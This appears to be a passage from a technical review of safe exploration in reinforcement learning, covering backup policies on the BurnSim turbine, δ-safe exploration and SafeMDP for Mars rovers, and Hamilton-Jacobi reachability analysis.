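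The agent collects the data for the estimate as it explores. After trying an action, it switches to the backup policy and records the lowest reward on the way back. Each trip gives one sample, made up of the state, the action and that lowest reward. For an untried action, the agent fits a quadratic function of fuel and humming to nearby samples. According to the patent of Hans and colleagues, the fit uses the ten nearest samples by default, and more if those ten don't determine its six coefficients reliably.

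### Where the backup policy comes from

The backup policy takes over whenever the agent reaches an unfamiliar state and can't judge which actions are safe there. Its only task is to return the system to an area the agent knows, preferably by heading for a point or region where the system can stay.

Many plants already have a controller that does this. In BurnSim, the prespecified backup policy raises the fuel if the setting is 0.4 or lower and cuts it otherwise. The setting ends up alternating between 0.40 and 0.45, which reduces the humming by 28% every two steps until the humming reaches its floor. Above 0.5, the policy cuts the fuel as fast as the simulation permits, so it can recover from any state in that range where recovery is possible.

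Without such a controller, the agent has to learn a backup policy from recorded data. Ordinary reinforcement learning isn't suitable, because the policy with the highest total reward may not be safe. Hans and colleagues therefore changed the *Bellman equation*, the recursion that standard algorithms use to calculate the value of an action from the values of the actions that can follow it. Their version is

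Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ ranges over the states that can follow. The value of an action is the lower of its immediate reward and the best value available afterwards, in the worst case over chance. Unlike Heger's worst-case criterion, it doesn't add up the rewards, so a later reward can't make up for a disaster.

An algorithm can solve the equation by applying it repeatedly. For the turbine at 0.95 with humming at 3, the best value is 2.40 after one round, −0.36 after two and −5.88 after three. It settles at −110.6 after nine rounds, when the calculation reaches the fuel setting of 0.5. After one round, the calculation covers only the next reward, so keeping the fuel constant looks best. From the second round on, cutting the fuel is better.

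Setting every Q to minus infinity also satisfies the equation, since the minimum of any reward and minus infinity is minus infinity. To avoid this solution, the patent's method starts every Q at plus infinity, so the first round sets each Q to its reward. The equation doesn't need a discount factor, because a minimum can't grow without limit as a sum can.

In the patent, Hans and colleagues average over the possible next states instead of taking the worst case. The two versions give the same result for BurnSim, which is deterministic. In a random system, many good outcomes could outweigh a rare fatal transition, so the average would not match the strict definitions in the 2008 paper.

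### Exploring one level at a time

The safety function is least reliable far from any data. The agent therefore works outwards from its starting area, using a number called a *level* to record how far it has gone. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The agent follows the backup policy until it settles in one area. All states visited on the way get level 0.
2. It picks an untried action in a state of the current level and checks it with the safety function. If the estimate is below τ, it marks the action as unsafe and uses the backup policy to return.
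3. Otherwise it takes the action. If this leads to a new state, that state gets the next level up, and the backup policy takes over. New states met during the return keep the level of the state before them, on the reasoning that following the backup policy doesn't make matters less safe.
4. Once the agent has tried or rejected every action at the current level, it moves to the next level. It stops when no actions remain or when it has enough data for a good policy.

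The agent also needs a way to return to states with untried actions. In a small system without randomness, it can store all known transitions as a graph and search for a path. According to the patent, this becomes impractical beyond a few thousand states. Alternatively, the agent can group similar states into clusters and solve a separate reinforcement learning problem that gives a reward only for reaching a target cluster. This also works in systems with randomness, but the route is less certain because the same action in the same cluster can lead to different places, depending on the exact state.

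### Two experiments

Hans and colleagues ran the method once with the prespecified backup policy and once with a learned one. Neither run produced a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the state space.

For the second run, a teacher supplied a recorded trajectory of 324 transitions. According to the patent, the agent solved the altered Bellman equation for the recorded states and set the value of any action the teacher hadn't tried to minus infinity, so that the backup policy would never choose it. In states missing from the recording, the policy copied the action from the nearest recorded state. The policy mostly moved the fuel towards 0.5, but in some states it repeated a suboptimal action because the teacher had tried no other.

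The learned backup policy reduced humming more slowly than the prespecified one. Its return trips therefore included lower rewards, the safety function rejected actions earlier, and the agent explored a smaller area. The agent also needed about 98,000 steps, compared with about 52,000 in the first run.

The two runs differed in more than the backup policy. The first used graph search and rounded the humming to the nearest 0.02 after every step, which changed the simulation. The second used clusters and left the simulation unchanged. Hans and colleagues attribute the extra steps partly to the clusters. A weaker backup policy must lower the min-reward function, so it plausibly explains the smaller area, but the experiments don't isolate its effect.

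The researchers then trained controllers on the collected data, using two methods. Dynamic programming solved the problem for the recorded states and borrowed the nearest known state elsewhere. Neural Fitted Q-Iteration trained a neural network to estimate the values of actions. The best possible policy earns an average reward of 1.166 per step. The trained controllers earned:

| Source of the data | Dynamic programming | Neural Fitted Q-Iteration |
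|---|---|---|
| First run (prespecified backup policy) | 1.164 | 1.166 |
| Second run (learned backup policy) | 1.132 | 1.166 |

Even the lowest result was within 3% of the optimum. A turbine that stays at a fuel setting of 0.5 with the least possible humming earns exactly 1.0 per step. A controller can earn more only by going above 0.5 for a while and returning before the humming becomes too strong, so it needs data from exploring those higher settings. The smaller explored area still contained every region that the optimal policy visits.

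The neural network's perfect scores are weaker evidence that this training method is reliable. Hans later found that the quality of the method's policies often oscillates during training and that the risk of ending up with a poor one is considerable, so safely collected data can still yield a bad controller.

### What the designer still has to supply

Hans and colleagues write that "in practical applications a safety function can hardly be specified in advance." This is true of the min-reward function, because writing it down for BurnSim requires a list of the growth factors at every fuel setting, which isn't available for a real turbine. Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, later proposed an approach that needs no global safety function.

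But the 2008 method learns only the look-ahead. The designer still specifies what counts as damage, through the reward and its threshold, which can be awkward, as in BurnSim. A transition to a fuel setting of 0.5 is fatal if the humming exceeds 7.2, while at 0.95 the limit is 10.9. The limits differ only because higher power earns more reward, which offsets the penalty for humming. If a combustion chamber breaks at the same level of humming whatever the power, no single threshold on this reward can represent that limit. Geibel and Wysotzki had already argued for keeping a plant's yield separate from the risk of an explosion. A separate score, such as the permitted humming minus the actual humming, would avoid the problem without changing the rest of the method.

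The safe-start requirement is easier to meet on a plant that already runs under a working controller. It is less clear whether that controller can be trusted as a backup policy, because years of normal operation show only that it works in the states the plant normally visits, and an exploring agent relies on it to recover from other states. A learned backup policy has a similar weakness where its training data are sparse.

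The estimates also have to hold beyond the data, and in BurnSim, extrapolating from quieter states can overestimate the safe limit. Suppose the prespecified backup policy takes over when the fuel is at 0.55. If the humming is below about 3.9, the lowest reward on the way back comes at a fuel setting of 0.40, where the turbine produces little power. With louder humming, the lowest reward comes earlier, while the humming is still near its peak. A quadratic that fits the quieter cases perfectly would put the limit at a humming level of 9.0, but the true limit is 7.17. The agent avoids this mistake only if it has samples from louder states before it approaches the limit, which is a good reason to expand gradually. Hans and colleagues list error estimates for the safety function among their open questions, along with random systems and systems with many state variables.

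A neural network can make a similar mistake. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), the agent has a fixed, pretrained safety policy to fall back on. The paper considers a critic that predicts how many steps the agent needs to get back to safety. The true number is infinite in states from which the agent cannot return, but a network's output changes continuously, so the critic tends to label some of these states safe.

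BurnSim has two state variables and no randomness, so its results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a real turbine. A real controller has to deal with air temperature and pressure, emissions and combustion dynamics, and Hans notes that one set of measurements usually isn't enough to determine the turbine's state. The 2008 team planned to try the method on a real plant. Hans's thesis doesn't pursue that plan, and leaves applying its own methods to a real system for future research. A later Siemens patent, *Method for the computerized control and/or regulation of a technical system* (Brummel, Dull and colleagues, 2018), uses a simulation model for checks while the controller explores unknown states.

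Researchers still use backup policies, but now put more effort into improving them before exploration starts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024), Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues first train a backup policy to evade obstacles from arbitrary starting states. While the robot learns other tasks, this policy helps estimate the risk of a collision and supplies an alternative action when the risk is too high. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines several backup policies and trains an additional one to enlarge the region the agent may explore, which addresses the limitation Hans and colleagues saw in their second run.

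*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) does without a backup policy. It requires only an initial set of states known to be safe and an assumption about how smoothly the safety score varies between neighbouring states.

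## 2012 to 2018: exploring when the safety score is unknown

Hans and colleagues did not establish how far an exploring agent can trust its own safety estimates. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers added error bounds to these estimates so that an agent could identify unvisited states that were very probably safe. Their usual test case was a Mars rover, which has to judge slopes it has never driven on while radio signals from its operators take many minutes to arrive.

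*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defined safety as the ability to return. The proofs that standard exploration algorithms learn efficiently assumed an *ergodic* environment, in which some policy leads from any state to any other, so an agent can eventually undo every mistake. Most physical systems aren't ergodic. A crashed helicopter can't take off again, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift can't get back up.

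### The chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent starts from a home state and has a *belief*, a probability distribution over the ways its environment might work. A recall signal can arrive at a random time T. The agent's exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy such that

P( the agent gets home | it explores until T and then follows the return policy ) ≥ δ.

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's ignorance. With δ = 0.98, a helicopter has a 98% chance of landing safely whenever its operator ends the experiment.

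The same return policy has to work for the agent's whole belief. If the agent knows that either left or right leads home but not which, and a wrong turn is fatal, then it isn't safe, even though a way home certainly exists.

Moldovan and Abbeel object that earlier methods, including that of Hans and colleagues, plan with the average of the belief, which isn't enough either. Suppose the only way home is up a step, and the rover has an 80% chance of being able to climb it. It either can or can't, however often it tries, so its chance of getting home is 80%. In the average model, each attempt has a fresh 80% chance of success, so a rover that can keep trying has a 100% chance of getting home.

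To fix this, they subtract a correction for every attempt at an uncertain move. For a move that works with probability p, the correction is 2p(1 − p), which here is 0.32. In the average model the rover needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts, so the corrections add up to 0.4 and the estimated chance of getting home falls from 1 to 0.6, while the true chance is 0.8. The estimated chance of failure is therefore twice the true one in this case, but the method never underestimates it.

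### Why the exact calculation is out of reach

The correction is a compromise because finding the best δ-safe policy exactly is *NP-hard*. No known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the problems get larger.

The proof turns 3SAT, a standard hard puzzle, into an exploration problem. The agent's route home passes through a row of gates, each with three doors. Hidden switches control the doors, and one switch may open doors in some gates while closing doors in others. The agent knows the wiring but not the switch positions. It has some chance of getting home only if at least one setting of the switches opens a door in every gate. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the 3SAT puzzle, so any method that could always determine whether the agent had a chance of returning could also solve 3SAT.

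With the correction, the problem splits into two problems that standard methods can solve. The first is to find the best return policy and its chance of success from each state. The second is to find the best exploration policy whose average chance of return is at least δ. The resulting policy is provably safe under the belief but may explore less than the best safe policy.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a map of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. They measured how much each 15,000-step run reduced the entropy (the total uncertainty) of the rover's height map:

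| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it quickly got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the uncorrected average model did just as badly, even with a safety requirement of 98%. Caution helped the rover learn more here, although a 30% risk of losing it would be hard to justify. A requirement of 100% was impossible to meet.

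Moldovan and Abbeel also argued against defining safety by a set of safe states. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a crash, an agent that takes it once is 99% safe, but one that repeats it forever will certainly crash. Both agents take the same action in the same state, so labeling the state safe or unsafe cannot distinguish them. This objection applies whenever a designer accepts some risk at each step, but not when actions have no random effects, as in the setting of SafeMDP, the best-known algorithm of this period.

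### Predicting the score of an unvisited state

Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause presented SafeMDP in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. The agent knows exactly where each action leads but doesn't know the safety scores. It can measure a state's score, with some noise, only by visiting it. It starts in a small set of states known to be safe.

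To predict the other scores, SafeMDP uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every state a mean and a standard deviation for its score. The designer chooses a *kernel* k(s, s′), which states how strongly the scores of two states vary together, usually more strongly the closer they are. After t measurements y, the predictions are

μ(s) = kₛᵀ (K + ω²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − kₛᵀ (K + ω²I)⁻¹ kₛ,

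where kₛ lists the kernel values between s and the measured states, K holds the kernel values among the measured states, I is the identity matrix and ω² is the variance of the noise.

For example, suppose every score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 before any measurement, and the agent then measures a score of 3 at one state with almost no noise. For a nearby state whose score has a correlation of 0.9 with the measured score, the mean becomes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the standard deviation falls to 2√(1 − 0.9²) = 0.87. For a more distant state with a correlation of 0.5, the mean becomes 1.5 and the standard deviation falls only to 1.73.

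SafeMDP turns each prediction into a confidence interval, μ ± √β σ, where β sets the level of caution. With √β = 2, the nearby state's interval runs from 0.96 to 4.44, so the state is very probably allowed. The distant state's interval runs from −1.96 to 4.96, so that state could be allowed or not. As measurements accumulate, SafeMDP keeps only the overlap of all the intervals it has calculated for a state. The lower bound therefore never falls, and a state certified as safe stays certified.

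### From one measurement to five metres of ground

To certify states it hasn't visited, SafeMDP also assumes that the score can't change faster than a known rate L, the Lipschitz constant. If low(s′) is the lower confidence bound at a certified state s′, and d(s, s′) is the distance from there to another state s, then s passes the test when

low(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ 0.

Suppose the lower bound is 1.0 and the score changes by at most 0.2 per metre. Three metres away, the score is at least 1.0 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. Five metres away it is at least 0, so every state up to that distance is known to be safe. At six metres the guaranteed minimum is −0.2, so the agent can't yet rule out that the state there is unsafe, though it may well be harmless.

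The agent can then drive to the edge of the five-metre circle and measure again. If the lower bound there is 0.6, the test certifies another three metres beyond the edge. If the bound is close to zero, the safe region stops growing in that direction.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give a short proof for the same rule. The initial states are allowed by assumption. If every state certified so far is allowed and the confidence intervals are correct, then for any newly certified state

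l(s) ≥ l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ low(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ 0,

so the new state is allowed too. The first inequality is the smoothness assumption and the second requires a correct interval.

### A cliff three metres away

Suppose a cliff lies 3 m from the rover. The ground up to the edge is flat and scores at least 1.0, but beyond the edge the score drops to −10. With L = 0.2, the test gives a lower bound of 0.4 on the score at the edge and still certifies everything within 5 m, including the 2 m beyond the edge, so the rover drives off the cliff.

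The arithmetic is correct, but the smoothness assumption is false. On a one-metre grid the score falls by 11 between neighbouring squares, so the true L is at least 11 per metre. With L = 11, a lower bound of 1.0 certifies only states within 9 cm, so the rover can't leave its first square. With L = 0.2 the rover falls off, and no value between the two makes it both safe and useful on this ground.

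More measurements on the flat ground don't help, because they narrow the confidence intervals and can extend the certified area past the edge. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel leads to the same mistake even without the Lipschitz test, since it predicts that the next metre will resemble the last few. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can guarantee safety without prior knowledge of the score, for instance if the score is discontinuous.

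Using the distance to the cliff edge as the safety score can solve the problem. This distance changes by at most one metre per metre travelled, so L = 1 is always correct. A rover 3 m from the edge would have a score of 3 and certify only the ground within 3 m. But it would need a camera or range finder to detect the edge from a distance, because measuring only the ground beneath its wheels would give it no warning.

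### A way in and a way out

Passing the score test isn't enough for SafeMDP to certify a state. The agent also needs a way in and a way out.

A state is *reachable* if one action leads to it from a state that is already certified. This excludes an island of good ground surrounded by dangerous slopes. A state is *returnable* if the agent can get back from it to the previously certified region using only states that pass the score test. SafeMDP finds the returnable states by working backwards from the certified region. It adds every state that passes the score test and has an action leading into the region, then repeats this with the enlarged set until it finds no more.

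SafeMDP keeps the rover out of a crater whose walls it can descend but not climb. The crater's flat floor passes the score test and the rover can reach it, but it isn't returnable. Requiring returnability is stricter than requiring the rover to stay in the safe region. A rover parked on the crater floor could avoid the failure set forever, so its safety value V is not negative, but it could never leave. Returnability therefore protects the mission as well as the rover. It also removes the need for the backup policy that Hans and colleagues used, because an agent that knows where every action leads can plan its own way back.

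### Choosing where to measure

An agent could waste most of its time confirming what it already knows, so SafeMDP gives priority to *expanders*, certified states where a high safety measurement would certify a new state. To find them, it checks whether using a certified state's upper confidence bound instead of its lower one would bring an uncertified state into the safe region.

Suppose again that L = 0.2 and an uncertified state is 6 m from the agent's candidate spot. If the score at the spot lies between 1.0 and 1.4, the spot is an expander, because a reading of 1.4 would guarantee a score of at least 1.4 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.2 at the uncertified state. If the score lies between 1.0 and 1.1, even a reading of 1.1 would guarantee only −0.1, so visiting the spot wouldn't help certify that state.

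Each round of SafeMDP runs as follows:

1. Update the confidence intervals and find the states that pass the score test.
2. Remove those that the agent can't reach or can't return from.
3. Among the remaining expanders, pick the one with the widest confidence interval.
4. Drive there by the shortest certified path, measure the score and start again.

The algorithm stops when there are no expanders left or when the widest interval among them is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

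### The theorem and its price

The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits a state with a negative score. Here δ is the permitted chance of failure, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel use it for the required chance of success. The theorem also guarantees that, after a finite number of measurements, the agent has certified everything that any algorithm could certify to accuracy ε from the same starting set without taking risks.

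The theorem assumes that

- the agent knows the transitions, and they aren't random;
- the score obeys the known Lipschitz constant L;
- the score is smooth in the sense of the chosen kernel, with a known bound B on its roughness;
- the measurement noise is bounded and averages zero;
- the starting states are safe, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.

It also requires a particular level of caution,

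βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ),

where γₜ is the most information that t measurements could provide about the score. For t = 525 and δ = 0.05, log(t/δ) is 9.26 and its cube is 794. Even if γₜ were only 1, β would exceed 238,000, and the interval would extend 488 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Nobody would run a rover on that basis, and the team didn't.

### A crater on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, using satellite height data at one-metre resolution. Their simulated rover could climb slopes of at most 30 degrees. They set the limit at 25 degrees to leave a margin, so a one-metre step was allowed if it gained no more than tan 25° = 0.47 m in height. The score depended on the direction of travel, since the rover could go down slopes that it couldn't climb. They modelled the heights with a Gaussian process and computed the scores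 from the height differences.

The rover started on fairly level ground with a hill in one corner and a crater in another. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| SafeMDP without expanders | stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| No requirement to be able to return | soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
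| No safety requirement | crossed the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random moves | attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The comparison shows that the score test and the return requirement each prevent a different failure. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the team fixed β at 2 throughout instead of following the theorem. By the paper's formula, the interval then extends 1.41 standard deviations on either side of the mean, about 1/345 of the width calculated above. Even if the Gaussian process describes the terrain perfectly, the true value lies below such an interval about 8% of the time. The team says it aimed for safety in each iteration separately, because a guarantee over the whole run makes the agent too cautious.

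The rover also certified states directly from the Gaussian process intervals instead of using the Lipschitz test, and it used L only to choose expanders. The team had to tune the Gaussian process as well to get results that were both safe and useful, and a real rover on unknown ground has no map on which to do this tuning.

Murali and colleagues come closer to using what they prove. Their algorithm replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a radius λ. The estimate is off by at most Lλ, plus an allowance for noise that shrinks as measurements accumulate. On a Mars map of 40 by 40 squares, they set L to 0.08 per square and λ to one square. Their formula then bounds the error at 0.35 after one measurement and 0.12 after 25. Flat ground scores 0.55 on this map, where the limit is a slope of 29 degrees, so a single measurement on flat ground certifies squares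 as safe up to 2.5 squares away.

Their method is also fast, because each new measurement changes only the averages nearby, while the time a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of measurements. The exploration phase took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for a Gaussian-process method. The new method had no safety violations, while the Gaussian-process method drove onto unsafe ground once. The paper also reports that the new method certified nearly three times as many states, but this is doubtful because the reported total of 1,979 is more than the 1,600 squares on the map.

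The guarantee still depends on the choice of L. If L is 0.08 per square, flat ground cannot steepen to 29 degrees in fewer than about seven squares. If the terrain steepens faster than L allows, the proof no longer applies.

### Exploring only where it pays

SafeMDP maps all the safe states it can reach, regardless of their reward. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) added the goal of maximizing reward. The safety score and the reward are both unknown, and the agent models each with its own Gaussian process. It classifies states as safe, unsafe or uncertain. It then solves an optimistic planning problem, which treats all uncertain states as safe, and a pessimistic one, which treats them all as unsafe.

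If J_opt and J_pess are the values of a state in the two models, the agent moves to the certified neighbour with the highest

J_pess + η (J_opt − J_pess),

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the extra reward that might become available if the uncertain states turned out to be safe. Suppose one direction is worth 50 in both models, and another is worth 40 in the pessimistic model and 100 in the optimistic one. With η = 0.5 the second scores 70, so the agent goes that way. It ignores uncertain ground that would lead to nothing valuable. Optimism affects only the direction of travel, as the next state must always be one that the agent has certified.

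The team compared three methods on 100 random maps of 30 by 30 squares. They normalised the reward so that an agent that knew both the safety scores and the rewards from the start would earn 1.

| Method | Normalised reward | Share of map explored |
|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues | 0.774 ± 0.183 | 7.4% |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 0.740 ± 0.213 | 8.6% |
| SafeMDP | 0.701 ± 0.248 | 10.6% |
| Safety scores known in advance | 0.841 ± 0.089 | – |

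The differences are small compared with the spread between maps. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the lead over Moldovan and Abbeel's method is about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The lead over SafeMDP is about 2.4 standard errors, but SafeMDP was not designed to collect rewards.

The gaps were wider on two Mars maps, where the reward came only from a region of scientific interest. On the first map, the new method earned 36, Moldovan and Abbeel's method 29 and SafeMDP 5. On the second, they earned 67, 45 and 0. These appear to be results from single runs, on maps that suit a method that heads for a destination. An agent that knew everything in advance would have earned 458 on the second map. The three methods earned much less mostly because they had to find the region first.

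Wachi and colleagues state in a footnote that they don't address hazards that are either present or absent, such as rocks and cliffs. This is a large exclusion for a Mars rover. Their model suits a slope that steepens gradually, but a boulder on level ground poses the same problem as the cliff in the earlier example.

### When actions have uncertain effects

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeMDP's sets to random movements with known probabilities, such as those of a rover slipping on sand or ice. A state counts as returnable only if some action has a chance of bringing the agent closer to the certified region and no chance of taking it to a state from which it can't return. The agent may slip several times on the way, but it can still return from wherever it lands, so in a finite environment it eventually gets back with probability 1.

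This avoids Moldovan and Abbeel's objection to sets of safe states, because if no single attempt at an action can cause a disaster, repeating the action can't cause one either. But it also rules out any action that could make the robot skid into uncertain ground, however unlikely the skid. Keeping track of such sets is impractical on continuous terrain, so Shinde and colleagues drop the return requirement there. The robot then avoids unsafe states but may get stuck.

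If the probabilities are also unknown, the agent has to estimate them from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) looks for a set of states in which the agent can stay for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. It assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features, that the designer has specified which states are allowed, and that a small safe set is available at the start. The agent uses the data it has collected to propose a larger set, then has to test that set on new, independent data. It can't use the first batch to certify the set, because it chose the set for looking safe in that batch.

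They tried this on MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With each of two learning algorithms, the method increased the number of training runs without violations from 9 of 30 to all 30. The number of runs reaching the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm but fell from 23 to 20 for the other, probably because the car needs to build up speed near the edge of the allowed region. As in the SafeMDP experiment, the team tuned the width of the confidence bounds by hand instead of using the value from the theory.

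### How far the region can grow

With a better model of the environment, an agent can certify more states as safe, and exploring those states lets it collect data to improve the model further. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study where this process ends in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. Their agent knows the safety score but not the effects of its actions, the reverse of SafeMDP.

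For each action in each state, the agent keeps a list of possible next states. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find the largest set of allowed states and actions for which every possible next state is also in the set.
2. Try every action in the set and replace its list with the one outcome observed.
3. Outside the set, delete every outcome that conflicts with what the agent now knows. If two state-action pairs are a distance D apart, their outcomes can be at most L·D apart.

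The certified region never shrinks and the lists never get longer, so in a finite environment the process must stop. Yang and colleagues call the end point an *equilibrium*. The certified region may still be smaller than the true safe region at that point, because the agent can be uncertain about actions just beyond the edge and has no safe way to try them.

They also prove that some smoothness assumption is unavoidable. The agent collects data only inside the region, but it can expand the region only by learning more about what lies outside. The data help with this only if some rule connects the inside to the outside. SafeMDP needs such a rule for the safety score, and methods that grow a region with a Lyapunov function usually need one for the dynamics.

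Three small simulations had no violations, and the final region covered 100% of the true maximum safe region for a mass moving along a line, 96% for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle and 52% for a pendulum. The pendulum's figure may be low because the equilibrium is smaller than the maximum safe region, or because the algorithm stopped before reaching the equilibrium. It could stop early because deleting every impossible outcome is another NP-hard problem, and the team used an approximation.

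These results depend heavily on the settings. For the moving mass, the true L is 1.73:

| Assumed L | Share of the true maximum certified |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 0.8% |

An overestimate of 10% only added two rounds, but one of 16% stopped almost all growth. The size of the starting area had a similar effect. The agent certified everything when it knew the exact dynamics within a radius of 2 around the centre, but only 0.4% when the radius was 1. Growth seems to need a minimum amount of initial knowledge, below which each round reveals too little to start the next.

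The method also assumes that actions have no random effects, that the initial lists contain the true outcomes and that the agent can start a run from any state. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so the current version suits only small problems.

Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value of L and lowering it until the region grows to a useful size, without going below the true value. A designer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating it from the steepest changes in recorded data, but if all the recordings come from the flat side of a cliff, the estimate will be too low.

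## Reachability analysis: computing which states can still be saved

If a designer knows the safety score and the effect of every action, a computer can calculate the safe region in advance, so the agent doesn't have to discover it by exploring. The computer works backwards from the failure set. It finds the states that lead into failure whatever the agent does, then the states that lead unavoidably to those, and continues until it finds no more. Control engineers call this *reachability analysis*, or *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* after the equation it solves in continuous time. The failure set and all the states from which the agent can no longer avoid it form the *backward reachable tube*, and the safe region is everything outside the tube.

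### One step at a time

The safety value function V(s) is the lowest score met from s onward under the safest policy. Comparing every policy would take far too long, but a one-step equation makes this unnecessary. The lowest score from now on is either the current score or the lowest score from the next state on, whichever is smaller. The agent can't change its current score, so the best it can do is pick the action whose next state has the highest V. Therefore

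V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, use this equation for robot arms and drones. It has no discount factor, so a crash a thousand steps away lowers V as much as a crash on the next step.

An algorithm can solve the equation by setting V equal to l at every state, then using the right-hand side to update V at every state in repeated rounds until V stops changing. After k rounds, V at a state is the lowest score the agent will encounter within the next k steps if it acts to keep that lowest score as high as possible.

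Suppose a robot stands near an icy slope with a pit at the bottom. Its score is the distance in metres to the nearest wall or pit, and is negative inside the pit. The robot can stay on level ground or move to the top of the slope, and from there it can go back or step onto the ice. Once on the ice, it slides all the way down into the pit.

| State | Score l | Possible next states | V after round 1 | V after round 2 |
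|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, level ground | 3 | A, B | 3 | 3 |
| B, top of the slope | 2 | A, C | 2 | 2 |
| C, icy slope | 5 | D | 1 | −2 |
| D, foot of the slope | 1 | E | −2 | −2 |
| E, pit | −2 | E | −2 | −2 |

A third round changes nothing, so the safe region consists of A and B. State C has the highest score of the five but is a trap. A robot at B that chose its next state by score would step onto the ice, while one that chose by V would go back to A. After one round, C still has a value of +1 because the pit is two steps away. Yang and colleagues' car crashed for the same reason when it looked only a few steps ahead.

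The equation that Hans and colleagues used in 2008 to learn a backup policy has the same form. Suppose that actions have no random effects and that the reward depends only on the state reached, so that l(s′) = r − τ. Subtracting the threshold τ from both sides of their equation gives

Q(s, a) − τ = min{ l(s′), max over a′ of [ Q(s′, a′) − τ ] }.

This is the equation for V at the next state, so Q(s, a) − τ equals V(s′). Both equations have the same false solutions, and initializing V to l avoids them. Their paper cites no work on reachability, although Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin had published a continuous-time version in 2005.

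### The wind as an opponent

Real machines don't follow their models exactly. Reachability analysis usually represents the difference as a *disturbance* w, which can take any value within a bound set by the designer. An imaginary opponent picks the worst value at every step:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of min over w of V(s′) }.

The next state s′ now depends on both a and w. The opponent chooses w second and can respond to the agent's action at once. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the guarantee has to cover whichever possible disturbance is worst for the chosen action, and that this order of moves doesn't mean the wind reacts to the pilot.

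Some problems involve a second decision-maker. Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart horizontally. One aircraft is the agent and the other is the disturbance, so the safe region contains only positions from which the agent can keep that distance whatever the other aircraft does.

Adding an opponent can shrink the safe region but never enlarge it. If a gust can push the robot from B onto the ice whatever action the robot takes, V(B) falls to −2 and only A is safe. If gusts can also push the robot from A to B, the safe region is empty.

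The car from the first section shows how the size of the bound matters. Its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s², and a disturbance such as a downhill slope or a slippery patch takes away part of that. At 12 m/s, the safe region begins at these distances from the wall:

| Largest loss of braking | Distance needed at 12 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 12 m |
| 1 m/s² | 14.4 m |
| 2 m/s² | 18 m |
| 3 m/s² | 24 m |
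| 5 m/s² | 72 m |
| 6 m/s² | no distance is enough |

### The equation in continuous time

Cars and drones move continuously. Over a short time Δt, the state changes by f·Δt, where f depends on the state, the action and the disturbance. V then changes by about Δt·(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f), where ∇V is the list of V's slopes along the state variables. Putting this into the one-step equation, subtracting V from both sides and dropping the positive factor Δt leaves

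0 = min{ l − V, ∂V/∂t + max over a of min over w of ∇V·f }.

This is a *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs* equation. Either the present is the worst moment, so that V = l, or V stays constant while the agent and the opponent both make their best moves. The equation includes ∂V/∂t because V depends at first on how far ahead the calculation looks. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) notes that the set of unsafe states typically stops growing after some time, and uses only the final V.

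The braking formula passes this test. Without a disturbance, V = d − v²/12. If the driver brakes at u m/s², V changes at a rate of −v + vu/6. The best choice, u = 6, makes this rate zero. If the car coasts at 12 m/s instead, V falls by 12 m every second.

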